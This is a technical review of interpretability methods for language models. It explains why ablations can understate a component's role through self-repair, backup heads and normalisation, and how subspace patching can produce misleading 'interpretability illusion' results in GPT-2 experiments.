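Setting a feature to zero on prompts where it is normally active may hardly change the output, even if the model uses the feature. Later components receive a different input after the edit, and they may change their own outputs in a way that restores most of what the ablation removed. This self-repair can make a correct description fail its test, because the output reflects both the ablation and the later components' response to it.

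### Direct and total effects

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output once every later component has responded. The direct effect is the change when all later components keep the outputs they had in the intact run, so that only the ablated part's own contribution to the logits differs. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show how far apart the two can be with a network of two parts:

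$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Here u is the input, x is a component that copies it, and f is a later component that reads both. In one version, f = −x, so f always cancels x's output. In the other, f is zero when x equals u and equals u otherwise, so f supplies the input only when x fails to copy it. The table shows both versions for u = 2, with x ablated to zero.

| Version | Intact output | Output with x at 0 | Output with x at 0 and f frozen | Total effect | Direct effect |
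| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Self-repair | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | −2 |

Both versions have the same total effect and the same direct effect, but you can distinguish them by the output of the intact run. With erasure, that output is zero for every input, so it is correct to conclude from the total effect of zero that nothing from x reaches the output. With self-repair, the intact output of 2 comes entirely from x, so it would be wrong to conclude from the total effect that x plays no part in producing it.

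In real models, later components usually offset only part of a removal. If f restored 1.4 of the missing 2, the total effect would be −0.6, which has the same sign as the direct effect but is less than a third of its size.

### Early evidence from heads and layers

The first well-known example came from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the answer mainly to three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, which they called name movers. When they ablated these three, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, had produced the backup heads.

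McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's preferred token. Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller.

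In one example from "The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023), ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. The late MLP layers lowered the preferred token's logit in the intact run, and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP layers' share of the restoration increased with depth. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, and very little came from another component taking over.

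Some attention heads also compensate for an ablation by suppressing less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a token when earlier layers predict it and it already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. On the IOI task, the head also suppresses the correct name because the name movers predict it. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so the head suppresses the name less.

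To measure how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues calculated how much the ablation changed each later head's contribution to the logit difference, counting every head after the name movers, and divided each change by the sum of the changes. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total. The backup heads, by contrast, raise a name's logit, and they attend to the name more when the name movers are not copying it. Their trigger is only partly known. They responded about as strongly when the experimenters left the answer name's direction out of the change they received, so they must depend on something else that the name movers write.

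### Repair on ordinary text

IOI and factual recall are narrow tasks, and self-repair could have been peculiar to them. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore measured it on a million tokens of the text used to train Pythia-1B, an open model. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

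where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the head's direct contribution falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads showed self-repair, mostly in later layers, and the pattern held across model families and sizes. On average, self-repair made up for only part of a head's direct effect. On individual tokens, it ranged from almost nothing to more than the whole direct effect, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Because of this variation, the same ablation can look harmful on one set of a few dozen prompts and harmless on another.

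Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer. Pythia runs the attention heads and the MLP of a layer side by side, so the only step left after those heads is the final normalisation, known as LayerNorm. Adding a large vector to the residual stream shrinks everything else after normalisation, and removing a vector usually does the reverse. Let S and S′ be the factors by which the model divides the residual stream before and after the ablation. For a head in the last layer,

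$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct contribution falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the effect, even though no later component has taken over the head's function.

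Rushing and Nanda checked the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S was larger than S′ on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They call this figure a sign of the mechanism rather than a precise measurement, because the shares for individual tokens were so extreme that they had to limit them to the range 0 to 100%.

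They also traced some of the reduced erasure to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for a large share of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the strongest compensating neuron offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A researcher therefore can't identify the compensating neurons on a few prompts and assume that the same ones compensate on others.

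It is an open question why models compensate for a deleted component, since ordinary use never deletes one. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it also removes the signal that the job still needs doing. If that head fails, the signal remains and a later head responds. They found support for this on the IOI task, where the backup heads began copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They also mention informally that heads for some basic tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, did not seem to be repaired, which counts against the idea.

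### Finding the backups

A backup that is completely inactive has no effect when someone ablates it in the intact model, and neither does an irrelevant component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score based only on each component's behaviour in the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their method starts from a set S of components that the researcher already believes to be important. It then measures the effect of ablating each candidate u twice, once with S in place and once with S removed:

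$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

Here z with a subscript means the logits after ablating the components in the subscript. ℰ is the average squared size of the change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. The score is high for a backup component and about zero for one that matters equally in both conditions.

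On the IOI task, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads by their score, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking from the intact model alone reached 67%, and ranking by the effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the effect before, reached 76%. When they instead removed sets of three other heads, chosen to do about as much damage to the task, the figure dropped to 40%. The ranking therefore reflects which heads are missing, not just that the model is damaged. Rescaling by normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because holding the normalisation fixed raised the figure from 94% to 98%.

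High-scoring heads are only candidates, so Gong and colleagues tested whether they produced the repair. They ablated the name movers again while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 (with an uncertainty of 0.37) when they held eight random heads instead.

Outside this one circuit, the results are weaker. The score correlated positively with the repair that each head carried in eleven of twelve tests with other prompts and groups of heads, but the correlation averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers looked at heads that continue repeated text. Adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding the model's next heads of the same kind in only five. Even on the IOI task, when the name movers were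 removed too, removing the eight top-ranked heads came only somewhat closer to the effect of removing the known backups than removing eight random heads did (0.99 against 1.24 in logit difference). The method seems useful for shortlisting heads, but the freezing test is better evidence that a head on the list does the repairing.

### Whether the repair was already there

The eight known backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they did not act only when another component was removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that a later component responds to an earlier one with a fixed gain on every run, so self-repair is not a reaction to damage. On their account, deleting the earlier component reveals this gain, and the later component appears to switch on because the deletion is a single step.

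Telling these accounts apart requires removing the signal by degrees. Ahmad and colleagues take a matched pair of prompts, x and x′, that call for opposite answers, such as a true and a false version of one statement. Write a(x) and a(x′) for a neuron's activation on the two, m for the midpoint between them, and Δ for a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to the value v on prompt x then gives a dose of

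$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 is the neuron's natural value, −1 is its value on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint between the two, which favours neither answer.

Suppose the neuron is at 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5. This moves its activation further toward "false" than it is on the false statement. For the false statement, Δ is 4 and the same edit gives a dose of 1.5. Zero ablation therefore reverses the signal on half of the prompts and strengthens it on the other half. If the two activations were closer together, at 3.2 and 2.8, zero would be a dose of −15 for the true statement. The replacement value thus also determines how much of the signal an ablation removes or reverses, and this amount differs for every pair.

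The claim about a fixed gain takes the form of a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

E_r is how much the later component r contributes to the correct answer. The part own_r doesn't depend on the neuron, and γ_r is the gain. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight. If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact run, 1 when the neuron is at the midpoint, and 4 when the neuron has its partner's value. The component responds to the neuron in the same way throughout, even though its contribution changes from negative to positive. At the partner's value, a dose of −1, the neuron favors the wrong answer, so counteracting the neuron helps the correct one.

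Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then chose other neurons and directions using only the weights, keeping those that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 81 came after the main neurons and could respond to them. The gain was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81. It was negative in 52, the counterweights, and positive in 16. The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, predicted the contributions at doses of ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, all with a negative gain.

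These results favour a gradual response over a switch, at least between the natural value and its opposite. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off. The evidence that the response is gradual on individual prompts is weaker, because the fits use averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. If a component switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still be close to a straight line. The study covers one main task with a one-word answer and leaves open whether the result extends to other tasks. It also provides little evidence about how common counterweights are in general, because the directions were chosen for their readable connection to truth.

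The account also uses "opposition" loosely. It counts any head with a negative gain as a counterweight, even one that supports the answer in the intact run and supports it more after the ablation. The known IOI backups behave this way as a group. "Releasing an opposition" describes the heads that suppress copying well, but for the backups the older description is about as good, if corrected to say that they were never fully idle.

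Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because giving a neuron its partner's value doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas deleting a head's output usually does.

### Layers that oppose each other in ordinary runs

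If opposition is always present, it should be visible without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers had a negative cosine similarity, about −0.2 on average, while layers further apart did not tend to oppose each other. If two contributions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. Models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

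Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition to the contribution changed almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing contribution, most clearly in early layers. This looks like self-repair, and it fits the same linear trend as the opposition in ordinary runs, as Ahmad and colleagues' account would predict.

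It can't be the whole explanation, though. The two families without the pattern were Phi and GPT-2, and researchers have documented backup heads most thoroughly in GPT-2 small.

### Redundancy, and why patching and ablation disagree

An ablation can also have little effect if two parts carry the same information, even when no later component compensates. Suppose a model gives the right answer, scored as 1, if part A or part B is active. Both are active on a clean prompt, and neither is active on a corrupted one.

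| Run | A | B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A from the corrupted run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with A from the clean run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A from the clean run doesn't change the answer, so A isn't necessary for it, but copying A into the corrupted run restores the answer, so A is sufficient. Both results are correct, and a researcher who runs only one experiment will miss either that A is sufficient or that it isn't necessary.

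*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the difference between the two experiments. It defines an interaction term as the clean output, minus the output of each mixed run, plus the corrupted output, which is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the example. The effect of removing A from the clean run always equals the effect of adding A to the corrupted run plus the interaction, here 0 = 1 + (−1). If the model instead needed both A and B, both mixed runs would give 0 and the interaction would be 1. Removing A from the clean run would then reduce the output from 1 to 0, while adding A to the corrupted run would leave it at 0.

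The interaction is zero if everything after A is linear. Otherwise, it tends to be larger when A and the rest of the network differ more between the two prompts. On a task where the paired prompts differ in a single word, ranking heads by removal and by restoration gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.996). On the IOI task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the low measured importance of the backup heads to a negative interaction, as in the example with A and B.

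Patching and zero ablation can disagree even when a model's parts don't interact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses a model in which the parts simply add up. Patching in a part from another prompt changes the output by the difference in that part's contribution between the two prompts, while zero ablation changes it by the part's whole contribution on the current prompt. Either effect can therefore be large when the other is small.

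In an invented example, two features each add their activation to the logit difference, on top of a constant of −2. Both are at 3 on the source prompt and at 0.5 on the base prompt, so the logit difference is 4 on the source and −1 on the base. Copying either feature from source to base raises the logit difference from −1 to 1.5 and reverses the answer. Deleting either one leaves both answers unchanged, because the logit difference falls only to 1 on the source prompt and −1.5 on the base prompt. No other component compensates for the deletion, since deleting a feature on the source prompt still lowers the logit difference by the full 3. Someone who looked only at the answers might suspect self-repair. Measuring the output more finely rules it out here, but would not have helped in the example with A and B.

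Khemais supports the theory with experiments on small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Across 39 ablations, the additive model predicted the edited network less accurately when interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83). A gap between patching and ablation is therefore a reason to look for compensation, but it can't establish compensation without further tests.

### From heads to SAE features

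Most of this evidence concerns attention heads and whole layers. McGrath and colleagues list self-repair of features as an open question, and the later studies' main experiments don't settle it for SAE features. Ahmad and colleagues come closest because they study single neurons, and a neuron, like an SAE feature, adds one fixed direction scaled by one number. Several of the 2026 studies are preprints, so their results are more provisional than the earlier ones.

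Some of the mechanisms should still apply to features. Normalisation depends on the length of the residual stream, regardless of what shortened it. If the stream has length 100 and a feature with an activation of 20 is perpendicular to the rest, removing the feature reduces the length to 98, which causes the 2% rescaling in the earlier example. Removing a feature with an activation of 5 shortens the stream by only about 0.1%. So this repair should matter mainly for unusually strong features, or when an experimenter removes many at once. Copy suppression should apply to features that promote a word already in the text, because the suppressing heads respond to the prediction, whichever component produced it.

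There is less direct evidence of compensation for edits to single features. Duan found that later SAE features change when a single feature is edited, but this doesn't show that the changes offset the edit. The ablations by Templeton and colleagues measured total effects, so a small effect could mean either that the model didn't use the feature or that something compensated for its loss.

Under the dose formula, setting a feature to zero is less of a concern when the feature is sparse. If it is at 8 on one prompt and at zero on its partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −1, which corresponds to the partner's natural value. The problem returns when the feature is active on both prompts. With activations of 8 and 6, setting it to zero gives a dose of −7, far beyond the partner's value at −1.

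If later components always oppose a feature's contribution, they would interfere with steering too. If their response is linear and makes up for 70% of the loss when the feature is removed, it should also cancel 70% of whatever an experimenter adds. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering has needed values up to ten times a feature's maximum, since the correction they measured weakened once a layer's contribution more than doubled. They have not tested the idea on features. If they are right, a correct description of a feature's output could fail both an ablation test and a moderate steering test for the same reason, so failing both would be little more evidence against the description than failing one.

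Removing an SAE feature can also appear to trigger self-repair when no later component has changed what it does. The model may still give the same answer because a second feature represents the same property, or because the reconstruction error contains a trace of it. These two explanations are worth ruling out first because they take less work to check.

### Checks when an ablation has little effect

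The first comparison is between the direct and the total effect. If a feature has activation z and decoder direction d, setting it to zero has a direct effect on the logit difference of

$$-\frac{z\,(d\cdot w)}{S}$$

where w is the direction in which the final layer reads the difference between the two answer tokens, and S is the normalisation factor from the intact run. If this comes to −0.5 and the measured total effect is −0.1, later components have offset 0.4 on balance. They may have offset more. They could have lost 0.3 that they had computed from the feature and restored 0.7, and the comparison would look the same. For a feature in an early or middle layer the comparison is often useless, because such features may act almost entirely through later layers. Their direct effect is then near zero whether or not the model depends on them.

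A researcher can also repeat the ablation while freezing chosen later components at their outputs from the intact run. If the effect grows, those components were compensating for the ablation. The normalisation factor is the easiest to freeze, and Rushing and Nanda recommend doing so. Freezing attention heads or MLP layers is riskier, because their old outputs still contain whatever they computed from the feature. Freezing every later component leaves only the direct effect, so the researcher will miss a feature that works through later layers. Freezing only a few gives the rest of the network a mixture of old and new outputs that may not arise from any text. It helps to compare the result with freezing the same number of random components, using several random sets because those of Gong and colleagues varied a lot. Rushing and Nanda also suggest path patching, which changes only what one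 particular component receives from the feature. This avoids some of these mixtures but requires many more runs.

Joint ablation removes the feature together with its suspected backups. The right baseline is the model with only the backups removed. Suppose the logit difference falls by 0.2 when the feature is removed, by 0.5 when the backups are removed, and by 2.0 when both are removed. With the backups already gone, removing the feature lowers the logit difference by 1.5. Joint ablation gives false confirmations when it disrupts the task so badly that any further loss looks important. To check for this, the researcher should also remove the backups together with an unrelated feature of similar strength, and measure how much the model deteriorates on unrelated text. The effects of ablations also don't always add up. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144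 heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit. A negative result applies only to the backups that the researcher included.

Graded removal means lowering the feature in steps, for example from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0, and recording the output and the later components' contributions at each step. If those contributions change in proportion from the first step, the later components were probably already responding to the feature before the intervention. If they stay flat and then jump, a previously inactive mechanism has switched on. The researcher should look at single prompts as well as the average, because averaging many jumps can make them look like a gradual change. Intermediate values can also be artificial if the feature is either strongly active or absent on real text.

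Compensation by later components could explain any ablation that has no effect, so a researcher who proposes it needs separate evidence. She should at least identify the components that responded and show that freezing them restores the effect more than freezing random components does. If the output still doesn't depend on the feature after she has tested plausible backups and checked the other features and the reconstruction error, the failed ablation is evidence against the claim that the model uses the feature for that output on those prompts.

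## Patching a direction that works through a path the model does not use

Self-repair can make a feature that the model uses look unused. Subspace patching can cause the opposite error, in which copying a direction changes the answer as the direction's description predicts, even though ordinary text doesn't affect the answer through that direction. Makelov and colleagues worked out how this happens, demonstrated it in two language models and called it an interpretability illusion. Their critics accept the algebra but object to calling the effect an illusion.

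### Disconnected and dormant directions

Patching along a direction can change the answer only if the source and base activations differ along that direction and moving the activation along it can affect the output. If the direction represents a feature that the model uses, the same variation meets both conditions. But a direction can also combine two unrelated parts, one that differs between the source and base activations and another that can affect the output.

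One part of the direction is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the property but nothing later in the network responds to it, so changing it never affects the output. The other part is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but has about the same value whatever the property is. Copying the dormant part between ordinary inputs therefore does almost nothing, and this part affects the output only at values that those inputs don't produce.

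Let u be a disconnected direction and r a dormant one, both of length one and perpendicular to each other, and combine them equally:

$$v = \frac{u + r}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose the source exceeds the base by δ along u and equals it along r. The two activations then differ by δ/√2 along v, and the patch adds that much of v to the base:

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \frac{\delta}{2}\,u + \frac{\delta}{2}\,r$$

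The first term has no effect because later layers don't read u. The second term changes the output by moving the activation along r to a value that ordinary inputs don't produce. The patch measures the property along u, the disconnected part, and writes half of the difference into r, the dormant part. Patching along u or r alone doesn't change the output, because later layers don't respond to u and the difference along r is zero.

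This kind of patch can pass an obvious control. If the source and base agree on the property, δ is zero and the answer stays the same. If they differ, the answer changes in the matching direction, as it would for a real representation of the property.

An equal mixture of u and r gives the strongest effect. With v = u cos α + r sin α, the patch moves the activation along r by δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the direction with the largest effect will therefore tend to find this mixture unless another direction has a larger effect.

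### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is zero times the first unit, plus twice the second, plus the third. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is always zero, but it would affect the output if it weren't. The third carries the input to the output.

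If the base is x = 1 and the source is x' = 3, their projections along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 3/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1, 0).

| Run | Hidden state | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Base with the third unit from the source | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Base patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 |

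Both patches give the source's output, but in the last row the third unit still has the base's value of 1, and the second unit supplies the missing 2. The hidden states don't show which patch is better either. Every ordinary state has the form (x, 0, x), so neither (1, 0, 3) nor (2, 1, 1) occurs on any input.

### The experiment in GPT-2

A transformer's MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, then multiplies these by a matrix W, the down-projection, to return to 768 numbers. W therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, and every direction in it is disconnected because changes along it cannot affect the layer's output.

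Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading direction using the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. The name mover heads find this name using a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, which four heads in layers 7 and 8 write at the last token. The source prompt is the base prompt with the two names swapped where they first appear. A patch that transfers only the position signal should make the name mover heads attend to the repeated name, so the model should answer with it.

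They found their directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn which direction to patch so that the output matches a target. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Both sites come after the heads that write the signal and before the name movers, but earlier research on this circuit had found no significant role for the MLP layer. The test prompts used names, places, objects and a sentence template that were absent from training.

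Their main score is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before it}}$$

Without a patch, the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one averages about 3.5, a difference that makes the right name about 33 times as likely. A score of 0% means the patch did not change the difference, and a score of 100% means the two names became equally likely. Above 100%, the repeated name is more likely, and a negative score means the patch made the right name even more likely relative to the repeated one. A second measure is how often the repeated name became the model's top prediction.

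| What they copied | Logit difference removed | Top prediction became the repeated name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |
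| Its disconnected part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A score of 46.7% would lower a logit difference of 3.5 to about 1.9, making the right name 6.5 times as likely as the other name instead of 33 times. That is a large effect for one direction in one layer, but copying the layer's entire activation, which includes this direction, slightly strengthened the right answer.

The effects of the two parts, 13.5% and 0%, don't add up to 46.7%. To see why, write v_n for the part of v in the null space of W, v_r for the connected remainder, and Δ for the source activation minus the base activation. The patch changes the layer's output by

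$$(\Delta\cdot v_n)\,W v_r + (\Delta\cdot v_r)\,W v_r$$

The first term writes a difference along the disconnected part into the connected part. It is absent when the researcher patches either part alone. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the algebra predicts. If the output responds linearly, these lengths imply that the first term produced about 39 of the 46.7 points.

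Other measurements fit this explanation. The disconnected part separated the two name orders much better than the connected part did. In ordinary runs, the MLP layer's output varied only weakly with name order along the direction that the name movers respond to. After the patch, it varied strongly and the opposite way.

Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on the layer's trained weights. They built an MLP with random weights, scaled to match the size of the real layer's output, and trained a direction in its hidden activations. To keep the model's text sensible, they left the real layer in place and added only the change that the patch caused in the random one. This patch removed more of the logit difference than the patch in the real layer. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, so the success of a trained direction in an MLP layer is weak evidence of what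 that layer has learned.

Allowing more dimensions didn't remove the problem. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP activations scored 62%. Splitting each of its directions into connected and disconnected parts, then patching all 200 resulting directions, lowered the score to 17%. The second patch copies at least as much of the activation, but it can no longer write a disconnected difference into a connected direction. In the residual stream, the score stayed about the same after this split, at 200% compared with 190%.

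### The direction they accept

The residual stream direction does much better in these comparisons, and Makelov and colleagues consider it highly faithful to the model's computation. Removing its disconnected part only lowers the score from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 can be read by at least one later component, so "disconnected" is used more loosely here to mean that three name mover heads do not read the direction when computing where to attend. Those heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions. The projection of the learned direction onto these dimensions has 91% of the direction's length, compared with about half for a random direction.

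They also derived a direction without training on the output, by taking the gradient of the difference in the name movers' attention to the two names. This is the direction that shifts their attention most per unit of movement. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.04 for random directions. Patching along the gradient scored 111.5%. Only the heads already known to write the position signal had outputs along the learned direction that differed between the two name orders.

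The residual stream also has a structural advantage over an MLP layer, because everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through it at this point, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer. None of this evidence depends only on the size of the patch's effect. Patching the learned direction has a larger effect than copying the whole state, which raises a separate question about what DAS rewards.

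### Factual recall and fact editing

The second demonstration used GPT2-XL, a larger model of the same family, and 40 pairs of facts that it recalls correctly. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer at the last token of the subject, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Copying the activation along the learned direction often changed the answer, but copying only along the connected part of that direction, or copying the whole MLP activation, had almost no effect.

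This result helps explain a puzzle about fact editing. ROME (Meng et al., 2022) changes a stored fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the down-projection of one MLP layer. Hase et al. (2023) found that such edits can work in layers where patching experiments give no evidence that the model stores the fact.

The edit and the patch change the layer's output in similar ways. For a hidden activation x,

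$$\text{edit: } (b\cdot x)\,a \qquad\qquad \text{patch: } \big(v\cdot x_{\text{source}} - v\cdot x\big)\,W v$$

where a and b are the vectors that define the edit, known as a rank-one edit because its matrix is the product of these two vectors. Both interventions measure the activation along one direction and add a matching amount of a fixed vector to the output. For any patch, there is a rank-one edit with exactly the same effect at the patched token. The edit applies at every token, whereas the patch applies at one, but in tests this made a negligible difference to the model's answers.

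The reverse conversion is only approximate. A patch direction has length one, which limits how strongly it can act, so Makelov and colleagues allowed other lengths and set the projection to zero instead of copying it. In layers 20 to 35, this intervention closely matched ROME. When they removed the disconnected part, the intervention almost completely stopped working, with scores below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means certainty in the new answer.

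A successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact, because the edit may have worked through a dormant path. Using such a path is not a fault in the edit itself, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The connected part should always exist, because the down-projection can write to any direction in the residual stream. The disconnected part exists only if the down-projection's null space retains information from the residual stream. They found that the null space largely preserves the geometry of GPT-2 small's activations in every layer except the first. This makes the prediction plausible, but they have shown the complete effect in only two tasks.

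### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to both the concept and the experiments. Several members of the group had developed DAS. Atticus Geiger also co-authored the version that Makelov and colleagues published at ICLR in 2024, so the two sides overlap.

Their main argument is that good explanations can fail the test. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is supposed to be the true feature. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this direction splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the connected part keeps only 20% of the effect. With x = 1 and x' = 3, the output rises to 1.4 instead of 3. The supposed true feature is therefore also an illusion by the criterion used to identify the MLP direction as one.

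The figure of 20% depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues patched along the connected part at its own length of 0.45, whereas the original experiments rescale each part to length one. They write that rescaling would make the result worse, but by the algebra it raises the output to 3, the full effect. Even so, the test cannot single out the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, in this network. That direction also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, twice as much as the third unit.

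The objection is weaker for GPT-2. The toy network reads its hidden state along a single direction, so after rescaling, every direction that can affect the output has the same connected part. GPT-2's down-projection reads 768 dimensions, and the learned direction lost most of its effect there despite the rescaling. Copying the whole hidden state also changes the toy network's output to 3, but copying the whole MLP activation in GPT-2 doesn't move the answer toward the repeated name.

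Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, express this second difference as the angle between the direction in which the state changes from base to source and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. In the toy network the angle is about 72 degrees. If the angle is 90 degrees and the output responds linearly, copying the whole state has no effect, but patching a direction halfway between the two still does. They cite a case where the two directions were measured to be nearly perpendicular. The model's activations contained the moral framing of a text, but the framing had no measurable effect on its verdicts.

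Wu and colleagues also give a general reason why good directions have disconnected parts. Inputs move the activations within a limited set of states, and these states can vary along directions that later layers ignore. A direction that follows the ordinary variation will therefore usually include some of these ignored directions. Wu and colleagues agree that the pattern will be common in MLP layers, but consider it a fact about the geometry of representations. They think substantiated cases would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

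Wu and colleagues first criticise the score used as evidence. A fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50%, although the model's behaviour would hardly change. The model solves about 91% of the prompts, but patching the MLP direction changed its top prediction in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, since DAS had reached about 85% accuracy in their earlier research on another model.

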